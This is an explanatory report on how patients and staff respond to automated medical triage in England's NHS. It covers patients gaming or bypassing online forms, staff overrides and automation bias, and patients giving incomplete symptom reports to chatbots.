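# How patients and staff respond to automated medical triage: gaming, bypassing and over-reliance

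## What automated triage is and where people can change its result

Triage is the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care. Its most familiar setting is the emergency department, where a nurse assesses each new arrival and decides who can wait. A receptionist at a doctor's surgery does similar sorting when deciding whether a caller should have an appointment today, have one next week or try the pharmacist. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Triage and Navigation* (Shaw, Marjanovic and colleagues, 2026) describes triage at first contact with the UK's National Health Service (NHS) as often more about working out what the patient needs and which service should deal with it than about diagnosing a condition.

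Automated triage is software that judges the urgency of a health request or suggests where it should go. It may use fixed rules, statistical models trained on past cases, or language models like those behind ChatGPT. A patient, or a call handler typing on the patient's behalf, nearly always supplies the answers, and a patient or member of staff then decides what to do with the result. Patients sometimes alter their answers to influence the result, seek care another way, ask for help they would otherwise have done without, or ignore the advice. Staff sometimes work around the software or overrule it, and sometimes follow it when it is wrong. How well a tool works in a surgery or hospital therefore depends only partly on its accuracy on written test cases.

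### The main types

The largest example of fixed-rule questioning in England is NHS 111, a telephone line and website for people who need medical help but are not sure how urgently. Its software, NHS Pathways, is a series of linked algorithms. A health adviser with no clinical qualification asks the caller the questions on the screen, and the answers lead to an endpoint, which is a level of care and a time frame. According to NHS Pathways' *How it works*, questions about life-threatening problems come early in the call and questions about less urgent symptoms come later. The software assesses symptoms rather than diagnosing their cause, so the endpoint of a call about chest pain is "ambulance", not "heart attack".

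NHS Pathways handles over 15 million calls a year across NHS 111, its website and half of England's ambulance services, according to the Royal College of General Practitioners' page *NHS pathways national clinical governance group*. Clinicians can advise the call handlers or take over a call. The handlers also have some latitude. The patient's answers decide the outcome, but handlers are trained to probe and to spot danger signs, according to *How does NHS 111 determine the right course of action* by HUC, one of the organisations that run the service. People who use the website choose their answers alone, so no trained listener can notice if they sound breathless.

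Online consultation tools are web forms or apps through which patients send a request to their general practice without speaking to anyone. *The Use of Online Consultation Systems and Patient Experience of Primary Care* (Ge and Clarke, 2024) used 287,194 responses to a 2022 patient survey to compare a short free-text box with a longer form that mixes free text and other kinds of question. Among practices with the longer form, the odds of a patient reporting a good overall experience were about 20% lower where many people used the tool than where few did. Among practices with the short box, heavy use was associated with a better experience. This difference can't be credited to the box alone, because only 170 practices had it, against 2,423 with the longer form, and the short-box system also came with a single built-in way for staff to handle requests.

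Many of these forms only collect information, and a human decides what happens next. Shaw and colleagues call this assisted triage. Henrys, in *More people than ever using internet instead of phone to contact GPs*, quotes David Wrigley of the British Medical Association, the doctors' union, complaining that "the software simply does not filter out routine from urgent requests". A form becomes automated triage when certain answers stop the request and send the patient elsewhere, even if staff do all the sorting after that.

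Machine-learning ranking orders the requests in a practice's inbox. Shaw and colleagues describe systems that draw on the patient's request, the medical record and the capacity available that day, and that usually combine a learned model with hand-written clinical rules. These systems estimate urgency and suggest a next step, and a member of staff then reviews both. English practices already use products that advertise such features, though it is hard to tell from the advertising how robust they are. Researchers at the University of Oxford are testing a version in which the patient describes symptoms in a short text chat while the system assembles a summary from the health record, including a score for how complex the patient's conditions are. They reason that two people with identical symptoms may need very different responses. Such a system also depends a little less on what the patient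 chooses to type.

Language-model chatbots let people describe a problem in their own words instead of answering a fixed list of questions. They reply in prose, often with advice on whether to see a doctor and how soon. The reply depends on the wording, so two accounts of the same illness can produce different advice. When the chatbot is a general consumer product, nobody at the practice knows about the exchange unless the patient mentions it.

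In decision support for emergency nurses, the nurse rather than the patient enters the main complaint and measurements such as pulse and blood pressure. The software suggests an urgency level, which the nurse confirms or changes. NHS England's *NHS Pathways* lists emergency departments among the settings that use the rule-based system it describes. Much of the research on AI triage also comes from hospitals, and Shaw and colleagues found limited evidence from the first point of contact, particularly in primary care.

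### Red flags, over-triage and under-triage

A red flag is an answer that makes the tool treat a case as possibly dangerous and often send the patient to urgent care. During the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, some patients measured their blood oxygen at home. Under the rules NHS Pathways describes, a reading of 92% or less led to an emergency ambulance, while 93% or 94% led to more questions.

Over-triage means rating a case as more urgent than it is, as when someone with a strained chest muscle reports chest pain and is sent an ambulance. Under-triage means rating a case as less urgent than it is, as when a heart attack feels like indigestion and the patient is sent to a pharmacy. Both terms compare the rating with the patient's actual need, which may only become clear hours later. Sending the ambulance may still have been the right decision given what was known at the time.

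Designers of triage software tend to accept a good deal of over-triage, and a comparison of expected harms shows why. If an unnecessary ambulance does harm *a*, a missed emergency does harm *b*, and the caller has an emergency with probability *p*, then sending an ambulance does less expected harm than not sending one when *p* × *b* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *a*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *a* / (*a* + *b*). If, for illustration, a missed emergency were 99 times as bad as an unnecessary ambulance, the threshold would be 1 in 100. Among callers at that threshold, 99 out of 100 ambulances would go to people who did not need one, and the rule would still be defensible.

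Lack of information makes this worse. A nurse in the room can often rule out an emergency at a glance, but software working from a few typed answers cannot, so more patients stay above the threshold. Shaw and colleagues say that NHS 111 may send people to higher levels of care as a precaution when information is limited. Caution has a limit, because an unnecessary ambulance does more harm when ambulances are scarce. With the oxygen readings, the designers at NHS Pathways had to weigh the harm to patients who needed an ambulance and didn't get one against the harm to other callers if too many were sent.

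Cautious tools can still under-triage patients. Shaw and colleagues cite accuracy figures of about 48% to 90% for digital symptom checkers, with both over-triage and under-triage occurring depending on how patients report their symptoms and how the tool interprets them.

### One request from symptom to appointment

Consider an invented patient, a woman of fifty who wakes on a Monday with a cough and a tight feeling in her chest.

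Before any software is involved, the patient has to decide whether to ask for help. In this year's GP Patient Survey, a large annual survey of people registered with general practitioners (GPs) in England, 62% of patients had tried something else before contacting their practice, most often treating themselves or looking for information online, according to the Health Foundation's *Beyond the ‘8am scramble’* (2026). If she would have waited a few days but sends a request because the form is on her phone and takes two minutes, her request is induced demand, which would not exist without the new route. A long form or an expected struggle may instead put her off. Ge and Clarke found that patients at practices with heavy use of the longer form were more likely to have tried self-care before making an appointment. That could reflect useful advice or discouragement, and a survey taken at one moment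 cannot show which.

She could then telephone the practice, walk in, fill in the form, use NHS 111 or go straight to an accident and emergency department (A&E), and she will face different questions on each route. Suppose she starts the form, reports the tight chest and gets a message telling her to seek urgent care. She closes the form and rings the receptionist to ask for an ordinary appointment. This is called bypass, which means reaching care by a route that avoids the tool or its safety questions.

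Her answers matter just as much. She might say no to a question about chest pain because she thinks of what she feels as tightness, which is an honest answer to an ambiguous question. If she believes the true answer is yes but says no to keep her chance of seeing her own doctor, she is gaming the tool. Patients can also game it by overstating a symptom to get seen sooner. And she may leave things out without meaning to game the tool, because she says less on a form than she would in a conversation.

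If the software advises her to go to A&E, she still has to decide whether to follow the advice, and the practice may never learn what she did. If it sends her request to the practice instead, rated as routine, staff decide what to do with it. They can make an override, an open decision to reject the recommendation. For example, a doctor might read her request, disagree with the rating and book her in for the same morning. Staff can also use a workaround, which departs from the intended use of the system in order to get the work done. For example, a receptionist who has learned that the ratings are unreliable might copy every request that mentions the chest into a separate list for the duty doctor.

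The doctor might instead glance at "routine", skim the text and offer an appointment on Thursday. Giving the rating more weight than it deserves is automation bias. Staff over-rely on the tool when this bias leads them to accept wrong advice, and under-rely on it when they reject correct advice. An override can therefore correct an error or introduce one, so the number of overrides does not show how many were right.

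Shaw and colleagues point to research that describes triage as spread across technologies, staff and routines, with few decisions made at a single moment. Early steps therefore limit what anyone can correct later. If the woman left her tight chest off the form, even the most careful doctor will be reviewing a request about a cough. She may get her appointment on Thursday even though every later step went as intended.

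### Automated triage in late 2026

Since October 2025, GP practices in England have had to keep their online forms open throughout the working day, and 98.7% do, according to the UK government's *Almost every GP now offers online access for patients*. NHS England (2026), which runs the health service there, counted 83 million online requests in the twelve months to February 2026. Not all of these go through automated triage, because many forms only collect information.

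Surveys disagree on whether online contact has overtaken the telephone. In Office for National Statistics (ONS) figures reported by Henrys, online contact was ahead by autumn 2025, with 43.3% of people last reaching their practice online and 40.5% by telephone. The gap had widened to 47.2% against 37.7% in a later round, according to Pulse's *Vast majority of patients have ‘good experience’ of contacting GP practice*. But Ipsos' *GP Patient Survey 2026* (2026) found that 54% of patients had telephoned last time, based on about 637,000 answers to the question. The Health Foundation puts the online share in the same survey at 31%, up from 17% in 2024.

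Differences between the questions probably explain some of this. The ONS asks only people who got through to their practice in the past 28 days, includes contact about prescriptions, and tells anyone who tried several methods to choose the one that succeeded (*Health Insight Survey dashboard*). Ipsos asks how patients last *tried* to contact their practice, however long ago that was. Someone who gave up on a telephone queue and filled in the online form instead counts as an online contact for the ONS, but might give either answer to Ipsos. Online contact is growing quickly on both measures, and has overtaken telephone contact among people who recently got through.

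In July 2026 NHS England announced a faster rollout of an AI triage tool in the NHS App, after a trial at one practice in Sussex. The tool is due to reach more than 200,000 patients within twelve months and all users of the app by April 2028. According to NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times*, it adapts its questions to the patient's earlier answers, then either directs the patient to a service (a GP appointment, a pharmacy, A&E, a community service or self-care) or gives clinicians the information they need to set priorities. This suggests that some patients will go to a pharmacy or stay at home on the tool's advice without a clinician reading their request first.

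Patients will still be able to contact their practice in the existing ways, so bypassing the tool will remain easy, and many may want to. Pulse's *NHS England to speed up rollout of app AI triage tool* cites a Health Foundation survey from earlier in the year in which 49% of respondents were willing to use the feature, called "My NHS GP".

Staff at NHS 24, the telephone advice line of Scotland's separate health service, use a "clinical reasoning engine" from the publisher Elsevier to direct callers to anything from self-care to emergency services. *How NHS 24 and Elsevier are turning uncertainty* is the supplier's own account, and its suggestion that patients reach the right care faster needs independent evidence. The system's design may affect how much callers influence the result. With a conventional symptom tree, somebody has to choose the main complaint before the questions can begin,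 so a caller with a cough and a tight chest may be asked different questions depending on which symptom comes up first. The Scottish system is meant to let staff assess overlapping symptoms together.

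## Patients who change their answers or go round the tool

A patient who dislikes where an online form is sending her can change her answers, which is often gaming, or abandon the form and reach the practice another way, which is bypass. Both are easy to confuse with mistakes.

Gaming means giving a triage tool answers one believes are inaccurate in order to get a preferred outcome. A patient who reports a normal temperature because her thermometer is faulty has made an honest error, since she believes her answer, even if it gets her the appointment she wanted. A patient who knowingly understates how much he drinks out of embarrassment isn't gaming the tool either, if he gives no thought to where it will send him.

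"Bypass" describes only the route a patient takes, whatever her reasons, and implies no blame. A patient who telephones because she has no smartphone has bypassed the form, and so has one who telephones because a message on the form directed her to A&E.

When a patient games the tool, the request contains a false statement that the doctor may have no reason to doubt. If the patient bypasses the tool instead, a receptionist or doctor can often get the missing information by asking. An honest error can do as much damage as gaming, but clearer wording helps patients who misunderstand a question. It doesn't stop those who deliberately answer falsely, and it may show them which answer to avoid.

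### What patients can do at a red flag

eConsult, an online consultation tool that a company of the same name supplies to general practices, changes its questions in response to the patient's earlier answers. Certain answers bring up a warning screen with an instruction to ring 111, ring 999 or call the practice. The patient can then go back and change the answer. eConsult explains this in its guide for patient groups, partly as a way to correct mistakes and partly with a caution that the symptoms may be urgent.

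A patient who sees a warning from the triage tool might follow it, change an answer such as a pain score, or close the form and phone the practice.

Gaming is hard to identify when a patient changes a pain score, because only the patient can say what the right number is. Suppose a man with back pain rates it 8 out of 10 and the form directs him to A&E. He thinks about the patients he would expect to find there, decides he doesn't belong among them, and enters 6. He has learned something from the form's advice about what the designers mean by an 8, and he may now sincerely believe that 6 is the better answer. Another patient might make the same change while still believing that 8 was right. Only the second patient is gaming the tool, but a record of their clicks would look the same.

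Oaks Healthcare's *When submitting an eConsult, always remember*, a leaflet for one practice's patients, warns against using the "go back" feature to get past an emergency redirection. According to the leaflet, patients who do so put their health at serious risk, and staff may be unable to tell how ill they are because the amended form no longer contains the answer that triggered the redirection. The practice may have written the warning after a bad experience or as a precaution, so the leaflet doesn't show how often patients do this.

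Preventing patients from going back to change their answers would not clearly improve the tool. People press the wrong button on a small screen, and a form that didn't let them correct the mistake would send some of them to hospital unnecessarily. Determined patients could also start again with a new form. A better design might show the practice both the original answer and the new one. A doctor who saw that a patient had changed "severe" to "moderate" straight after a warning could ring and ask why.

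Telephoning can work simply because the person who answers can give out appointments. The form can only check a few typed answers against a cautious rule and direct the patient to a service. A receptionist may never ask the question that triggered the flag, and if she does, she can listen to how the caller sounds, ask a follow-up question or consult the duty doctor. A patient whom the form directed to A&E might therefore get an appointment at the practice within twenty minutes by phoning.

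He has learned that he spent ten minutes on the form without being seen, and that a phone call got him seen. Next time he will probably ring first. The practice then loses the written account of his symptoms, and he rejoins the telephone queue that the form is supposed to shorten. His conclusion is reasonable even if the form's cautious advice was correct, because he can judge only from his own experience.

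One of the instructions on eConsult's warning screens is to call the practice, so some patients who abandon the form and call are following its advice. Counting every call after an abandoned form as bypass would overstate how many people were avoiding the tool.

How often patients face this choice depends on how cautious the tool is. For *Unintended consequences of online consultations*, Turner, Morris and colleagues (2021) interviewed 19 patients and 18 staff from seven practices (the abstract says eight) in south-west and north-west England between February 2019 and January 2020. Only one of the seven had a tool with algorithm-based triage. A GP there complained that it flagged minor problems as needing to be seen. The practice manager described patients who wrote in about low mood in the middle of the night and didn't want an appointment, but whose requests arrived as safeguarding alerts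 (warnings that a vulnerable person may be at risk of harm). The researchers interviewed only two staff and one patient at this practice, so this is limited evidence. Still, patients who have had several false alarms from a form have some reason to take the next one less seriously.

### Overstating and understating symptoms

Patients both exaggerate to a tool and play things down because of what it does with worrying answers. According to eConsult's guide, the software redirects patients whose answers suggest they need more critical care than a practice can give, and highlights other answers so that staff see the request sooner. For a patient who wants to see a GP today, the most useful answer is serious enough for the practice to notice but not so serious that the form sends her to hospital.

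Suppose a hypothetical form highlights pain scores of 7 and above and sends anyone who enters 9 or 10 to A&E. A patient with a pain of 4 who wants an appointment today and a patient with a pain of 9 who dreads a night in A&E both have a reason to enter 8. The doctor sees the same score for both, although the first patient could wait and the second probably shouldn't.

Patients can't see the triage thresholds, so when they exaggerate their symptoms they sometimes get a result they didn't want. Rog, a GP in Cheshire, describes this in *Total triage as an antidote to selfish patients*, written after her practice had used an online triage system for a few months. When the practice asked for more details, some patients claimed red flags they didn't have, expecting an urgent GP appointment, and were directed to A&E instead. Rog also says that patients who don't like to bother anyone may play down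 serious symptoms, and she thinks the system helps the practice to spot them. This is one doctor's opinion column, and its title suggests that she was annoyed, but it shows how exaggeration can backfire on the patient and send a false alarm to the hospital.

Other GPs described the same behaviour to the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates risks to patients in England. They said some patients had given inaccurate answers to make sure they got the outcome they wanted, and called this "gaming" the tool. For *Digital tools for online consultation in general practice* (2024), HSSIB spoke to individuals and teams from 16 practices or local networks of practices, held four focus groups with 35 patients, and met five software developers along with regional and national bodies.

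This is good evidence that GPs believe it happens, but weaker evidence about the patients, because the GPs were describing other people's motives. When a form doesn't match the person in the consulting room, the doctor can't easily tell whether the patient lied, misread a question or had a symptom that has since eased. HSSIB doesn't say how many GPs raised the matter or how many patients they had in mind. It began the investigation because patients and staff had raised safety concerns, and it focused on those concerns rather than on the tools' benefits.

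The investigators also looked for harm in official records. Among 469 serious incidents that general practices reported between 2021 and 2023, they found 18 whose descriptions mentioned any kind of remote care. HSSIB notes that general practices under-report incidents, so the low number is not very reassuring. Incident reports are also unlikely to reveal gaming, since the patient would have to admit to it.

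HSSIB links the risk of gaming to structured forms, in which patients choose from set answers, rather than to forms with a free-text box. This makes sense because a patient who picks "severe" from a list and immediately gets a warning knows which answer caused it and can see the alternatives on the same screen. Patients writing in a free-text box get no such feedback, so they can still exaggerate but have to guess what a doctor would find alarming.

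Suspicion of gaming also affects patients who answer honestly. GPs told HSSIB that patients struggle to describe symptoms in writing and sometimes leave things out, deliberately or not. Because of these problems and gaming, some GPs did not trust online requests and insisted on seeing or speaking to every patient. This protects patients whose forms are misleading, but it also takes up time with those whose forms were accurate and who would have been happy with a message.

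### Ways round the safety questions

Choosing a different form may be the easiest way to avoid a form's safety questions. eConsult has separate routes for clinical problems and for administrative requests such as sick notes and test results. Oaks Healthcare warns patients that the administrative templates contain no important safety questions, offer no emergency advice and don't alert the triage team to urgent queries. Patients who use one for a clinical problem will wait longer for help, and the practice will ask them to resubmit the request.

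Some patients probably do this on purpose. Patients whom Turner and colleagues interviewed called structured questionnaires "laborious" and "off-putting", particularly for simple enquiries, and a sick-note request is a tempting short cut. A patient who knows her problem is clinical but chooses "administrative" to avoid the questions is gaming the tool, because her choice of form is itself an answer, and is also bypassing its safety questions.

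Others will do it in good faith. A woman who has just started a new blood pressure tablet might notice that her lips are swelling, which can be the start of a dangerous reaction. If she thinks of this as a question about her medication, she could reasonably choose administrative help, where eConsult's guide lists such questions, and she would then miss every safety question. According to the guide, the administrative team reviews these requests unless a clinician also needs to see them, so the first person to read about her lips may have no clinical training.

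Putting the full set of safety questions on every form would close this gap, but if requesting a sick note took as long as reporting chest pain, more people would give up and telephone. NIHR ARC West's *Online consultations guidance for clinicians and practice managers*, which was developed from the interviews by Turner and colleagues and a workshop with GPs, patients and policymakers, advises practices not to put people with simple administrative queries through a symptom checker. One or two screening questions at the top of the administrative form ("Do you have any new symptoms?") might be a sensible compromise, though patients could game those too.

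Many people go round the tool because they have little choice. Patients told HSSIB that when their practice insisted on the online form, those who couldn't manage it had to find someone to help, go elsewhere (such as an emergency department) or go without care. Some practices close the form early because they cap daily requests. Some also help patients bypass the tool. A GP told Turner and colleagues that staff informally fitted in older patients who turned up without an appointment, an option the practice did not advertise.

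People also use two routes at once. *Digital Healthcare Access and System Complexity in Devon* is a later report from Healthwatch Devon, Plymouth and Torbay, the local bodies that collect patients' views. The most frequent complaints in it are about online triage at GP practices, including delays after sending a form and uncertainty about what happens next. A patient who has heard nothing by the afternoon may well ring up too, leaving the practice with two requests about one problem. Different clinicians may then give different answers, or each may assume that the other has dealt with it, so the patient gets no answer.

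A practice can unintentionally reward patients for using one route rather than another. A GP told Turner and colleagues about a patient who had emailed a history that the GP couldn't follow. The GP gave her an appointment for the next day, which was a sound clinical decision, but reflected that someone else might not know how to send such a message and might still be on the phone trying to get an appointment. Written requests go to a doctor, who can offer an appointment and has reason to be careful with an unclear history, while a caller may only reach a receptionist who has no appointments left.

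The researchers called this inadvertent prioritisation of online users, and NIHR ARC West asks practices in its guidance to guard against it. The supplier eConsult assures patients that practices review online requests alongside calls and visits, with nobody "jumping the queue". It can hardly guarantee that, since each practice decides the order. However, the finding rests on one GP's account, which concerns an email rather than a triage form.

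At some practices a telephone call may well get a patient an appointment that the form did not offer, while at this GP's practice the written message did better. Patients who talk to their neighbours, or remember what happened last time, will use whichever route works locally. Giving unclear or limited information can also have opposite results. The emailing patient got a prompt appointment because her history was unclear, whereas Rog complains of patients who supply very little information, get a routine appointment, and then send an angry second request. A practice would have to check its own appointment book to find out what its patients are learning.

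### Hard cases

A man with severe lung disease might have a blood oxygen level that is always about 91%. During the pandemic, NHS Pathways used a rule that 92% or less meant an ambulance. A form with that rule would flag him every time he asked about his breathing. If he knows this and types 94, he is gaming the tool, because gaming depends on honesty and purpose, and he is giving an answer he believes is false to avoid the ambulance. He may still be right that he doesn't need one, in which case the false answer could lead to a better result than the true one.

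A patient whose normal oxygen reading is 91% but who habitually types 94 on the form risks doing the same on the day it falls to 85%. If he telephones instead and explains that 91% is normal for him, he gives no false information, and the person on the line can ask whether today feels different. For patients like him, bypassing the form is safer than entering a false reading. The form could also ask for his usual reading. GPs complained to HSSIB that algorithms which follow a single symptom miss the complexity of general practice, and this complaint applies most strongly to patients with long-term illnesses.

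Patients who exaggerate because an honest answer failed them last time are harder to judge. HSSIB found an example of such a failure among the reported incidents, though it did not investigate the case. A patient with a history of skin cancer was waiting for a non-urgent specialist appointment when the skin problem got worse. The patient sent an online request describing signs of a more aggressive cancer, but didn't repeat the history. Administrative staff assumed the hospital was already following the patient up and rated the request as routine. Two weeks later a GP made an urgent referral, and the patient eventually needed complex surgery.

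Nothing suggests that this patient exaggerated, but anyone who had been through the same experience would have good reason to do so next time. That would still be gaming, because the answer would be untrue whatever the motive. It might even correct an error, if the system would otherwise have rated the problem too low again. But exaggerating mostly harms other people, whose honest descriptions look milder by comparison and who may then learn to exaggerate too.

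Patients who play down their symptoms to avoid being a nuisance are harder to classify. A woman with crushing chest pain who sincerely thinks of it as "a bit of discomfort" is answering honestly, even though her answer is dangerous. But if she knows the pain is severe and writes "mild" so that nobody will send an ambulance, she is gaming the tool, although most people would hesitate to call it that when a patient is asking for less help.

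The definition also works fairly well for requests written by a chatbot. Suppose a man asks a language model to write to his doctor about his knee pain. If he reads the result and believes it, he isn't gaming, even if it is far more articulate than he is. If the chatbot falsely adds that the knee gives way on the stairs, and he leaves that in because it sounds serious, he is gaming. If he sends the text without reading it, the false detail is an error rather than gaming, because he doesn't know it is there. If a patient asks which symptoms would get a same-day appointment, mentioning those he really has is selective but truthful, while claiming any others is gaming.

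Most of the research is too old to cover patients who use chatbots to write their answers. Turner and colleagues finished interviewing almost three years before ChatGPT appeared. The closest concern in HSSIB's report came from GPs, who worried that staff might not notice when another person had influenced a request. This matters most when a vulnerable patient is at risk from that person. Practices had also told patients who couldn't use the form to have a relative, friend or carer fill it in. A daughter might change her father's "bit sore" to "severe pain" because she thinks he is being stoical. She isn't gaming the tool, because she believes what she writes, but the doctor still can't tell whose judgement "severe" represents. A chatbot that reworded a patient's answers would create the same difficulty.

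### How often patients give false answers

Most of this evidence comes from interviews, which can show what people do and why, but not reliably how often. Systematic reviews can't add numbers that the original studies didn't collect. Paule, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *Patient-facing online triage tools and clinician decision-making*, found 14 relevant studies from the UK, Sweden and Spain. Four reported that how patients used the system led clinicians to offer unnecessary urgent appointments. Three reported delays to urgent referrals, for example because patients played down symptoms to avoid calling the emergency services.

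Two studies appear in both groups, so this evidence comes from five studies rather than seven, and four of the five looked at eConsult. One of the two is *Evaluation of a Digital Consultation and Self-Care Advice Tool in Primary Care* (Cowie, Calveley and colleagues, 2018), a six-month evaluation in 11 Scottish practices where few patients used the tool. Paule and colleagues rated the study's quality as low. None of the 14 studies was designed to examine how clinicians make decisions from these forms, and the findings on gaming were incidental. eConsult pays half of the lead reviewer's doctoral studentship, but its only part in the design was choosing the broad topic.

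The review gives no rate of gaming. The other study in both groups, by Jones and colleagues in Devon and Cornwall, combined interviews with routine data on eConsult use. Such data are the most likely source of a figure, but a count of patients who changed an answer straight after a warning would include people who had corrected a mistake or honestly reconsidered. It would also miss anyone who already knew which answer to avoid, or who closed the form and started a new one.

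A large dataset doesn't solve this. *Association of Use of Online Symptom Checkers With Patients’ Plans* drew on more than 150,000 interactions with an online triage tool, but the researchers could not see whether the same person had used it more than once. Someone who answered the questions three times in different ways would have looked like three patients. With linked records, the researchers could have seen that the answers differed, but not which ones the patient believed.

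### A worked example

There is no measured rate, so this example uses invented numbers to show how much false answers could matter. A group of practices receives 1,050 online requests, of which 50 are urgent. When everyone answers honestly, the tool flags 45 of the urgent requests and 100 of the other 1,000. It therefore catches 90% of the urgent requests, and 31% of its 145 flags are correct. Five urgent and 900 non-urgent requests are not flagged.

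Suppose that 10% of those 900 non-urgent patients exaggerate their symptoms enough to be flagged. That adds 90 false alarms, for a total of 235 flags. The tool still flags 45 urgent patients, but only 19% of its flags are now correct. Suppose also that 20% of the 145 patients originally flagged play down their symptoms enough to avoid being flagged. If urgent and non-urgent patients are equally likely to do this, 9 urgent and 20 non-urgent patients are no longer flagged.

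| Patients' behaviour | Requests flagged | Urgent cases flagged (of 50) | Urgent cases missed | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All answer honestly | 145 | 45 | 5 | 31% |
| 10% of unflagged non-urgent patients exaggerate | 235 | 45 | 5 | 19% |
| 20% of those first flagged also play symptoms down | 206 | 36 | 14 | 17% |

When patients exaggerate, the tool still flags the same 45 urgent cases, but those patients can be harmed by longer waits. If staff can check 145 flagged requests in a morning, in no particular order, they would reach all 45 when patients answer honestly. If exaggeration raised the number of flags to 235, they would reach only about 28, and the other 17 urgent patients would wait while staff checked less urgent requests.

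Playing symptoms down does more direct harm than exaggerating them, because the number of urgent cases without a flag rises from 5 to 14. It is also harder to notice. If some patients played symptoms down and none exaggerated, the tool would flag 116 requests and 36 of them (still 31%) would be urgent. A practice that checked only how often its flags were right would see no change, because the extra missed cases would be among the unflagged requests.

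The result depends heavily on which patients play their symptoms down. In the last row of the table, 29 people do so. If all of them were like the man with lung disease on an ordinary day, the tool would still flag 45 of the 50 urgent cases, and slightly more of its flags would be right, at 22%. If all 29 were urgent cases who dreaded going to hospital, it would flag only 16. Counting changed answers would not distinguish these situations, so a practice would also need to find out what was wrong with the patients who changed them.

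## Why people tell a machine less

A triage tool can also receive too little information through incomplete reporting, where a patient leaves out relevant details without intending to influence the outcome. For example, a man might type "bad headache since yesterday" without mentioning that the pain reached its worst within a minute, because he doesn't know this matters or assumes a computer only needs the main point. A sudden severe headache can be a sign of bleeding in the brain, but his message doesn't show that the pain came on suddenly.

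A patient who leaves out a detail because he knows it would send him to A&E is gaming the tool, since he is giving an account he believes to be misleading. Patients also leave things out deliberately for other reasons, such as embarrassment about how much they drink. When a patient didn't think of a detail, an extra question ("Did the pain come on suddenly?") will often recover it.

### The experiment with 500 people

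How much patients write depends partly on who they think will read it. In *Reduced Symptom Reporting Quality During Human-Chatbot Versus Human-Physician Interactions*, Reis and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 500 people to write reports of simulated symptoms for either an AI chatbot or a human physician. The symptoms were those of two common conditions, an unusual headache and a flu-like illness. The researchers preregistered the experiment, recording their plan before they collected data, which left them less freedom to pick a flattering analysis afterwards.

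*Medical Information Provided to AI Is Often Incomplete* (University of Würzburg, 2026) found that people who believed they were writing to a chatbot produced lower-quality reports than those who did not. Their reports were also shorter, averaging 228.7 characters against 255.6. A language model scored how suitable each report was for a first judgement of urgency, using measures that physicians had validated. *SherlockMS and the Case of the Half-Truth*, a light-hearted column about the study, puts the drop in quality at 8%.

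The difference in length is about 27 characters, or a tenth of the report. A patient could use that space to write "it came on within a minute", which could change the urgency of a headache, or "Many thanks for your help", which has no bearing on urgency. The shorter reports could therefore have been just as useful, and the case for concern rests on the quality scores.

Because the researchers assigned people at random, it is fairly safe to conclude that beliefs about the reader caused the difference in this task. But most participants were probably describing an illness they didn't have, to a reader who wasn't going to treat them. Someone frightened by a real headache has much more reason to be thorough, whoever is reading, but may also feel too ill to type much. The university reports that the effect also appeared among participants who had the symptoms at the time. This makes pretending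 less likely to be the whole explanation, but even these participants weren't relying on the reply to get care.

Scoring by a language model could also have created a gap between the groups if the model gave higher scores to longer or more fluent reports. It would then have marked down a short report even if the missing words were padding. The physicians' validation makes this less likely. A model that was too harsh on every report would not have created a gap, since the same method scored both groups. The university warns that the effect could lead AI models to give incorrect advice. This is plausible, but the results it reports are about descriptions rather than triage decisions. Even a perfect score of report quality would not show how many patients received the wrong urgency rating, since a report can lose some detail without changing the rating.

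Both groups were writing, so the experiment doesn't show that patients say less on a form than by telephone. It also may not apply fully to a practice where staff read every request, because a patient who knows that a doctor will read her form is in some ways closer to the group who wrote to a physician. Practices where a doctor does read each form could try saying so at the top.

### Possible reasons for saying less

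Wilfried Kunde, one of the researchers, suggests that many people expect AI to match them to a standard pattern and miss what is particular about their case. Psychologists call this worry "uniqueness neglect". The team also mentions privacy concerns and doubts about whether algorithms can diagnose illness.

An earlier experiment by the same group supports distrust as an explanation. According to the University of Würzburg, people rated medical advice as less reliable and less empathetic when they believed AI was involved, even if they thought a doctor had used AI to help make the recommendation. But the experiment only covered receiving advice, and people might distrust a chatbot's advice and still describe their symptoms to it in full.

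Privacy seems a weaker explanation for this result, because people describing a made-up headache have little to hide. People may also worry more about revealing who they are than what is wrong with them. In *Chatbot-assisted self-assessment (CASA)*, a study that asked people about sexual health chatbots, participants were more comfortable disclosing sensitive health information than details that could identify them.

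Reis and colleagues varied only the supposed reader, so their experiment can't separate these reasons. It also can't rule out a more innocent explanation, that people who are used to chatbots expect follow-up questions and save the details for later. But a back-and-forth conversation doesn't fully solve the problem. In an Oxford trial of chatbots with the public, some users still gave incomplete information, according to Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself*.

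### When people tell a machine more

Many studies have also found people more open with a machine, usually about things they found embarrassing. *It's Only a Computer* (Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment for which 239 people signed up to talk to a virtual human, an animated interviewer on a screen that asked about matters such as sleep and nodded at the answers. The researchers told some participants that a computer controlled the interviewer, and others that a person in another room did. Whether a person actually controlled it varied independently of what participants believed.

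After exclusions, the analysis covered at most 145 people. Those who believed they were talking to a computer scored lower on fear of being judged (16.5 against 18.6) and on a measure of trying to make a good impression (56.3 against 59.8). Whether a human was actually in control made no difference to either score. One participant complained about the people listening in the next room and said, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there."

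These scores come from questionnaires participants filled in after the interview. The researchers acknowledge they had no objective measure of how much people disclosed. They also excluded anyone who gave the wrong answer when asked who controlled the interviewer, so the result applies to people who accepted what they were told about this at the start.

Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues (2017), in *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms*, compared how many symptoms people reported on forms and to a virtual interviewer. Their first study involved 29 members of the Colorado National Guard who had just returned from a year in Afghanistan, but the researchers excluded five because of technical failures. The soldiers answered three questions about post-traumatic stress on the official military health form, on an anonymous version of it and in conversation with the virtual interviewer. They reported more symptoms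 to the interviewer than on either form. A second, larger sample showed a similar difference that fell just short of statistical significance.

The soldiers didn't speak to a human clinician, so the study can't show that they would have told a person less. It may instead show that people disclose more in a friendly conversation than when answering a list of yes-or-no questions. In the first study, the soldiers also filled in the anonymous form before talking to the virtual interviewer, which gave them time to think about their answers.

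Anonymity may affect what people disclose more than whether they are talking to a machine. Lucas and colleagues cite earlier research in which soldiers reported two to four times as many mental health symptoms anonymously as on the official form, which goes into their military record. A general practice's online form resembles the military form more than the anonymous one, because it carries the patient's name and goes to people who may know her. A patient who would tell an anonymous chatbot about her drinking might not mention it on the practice's form.

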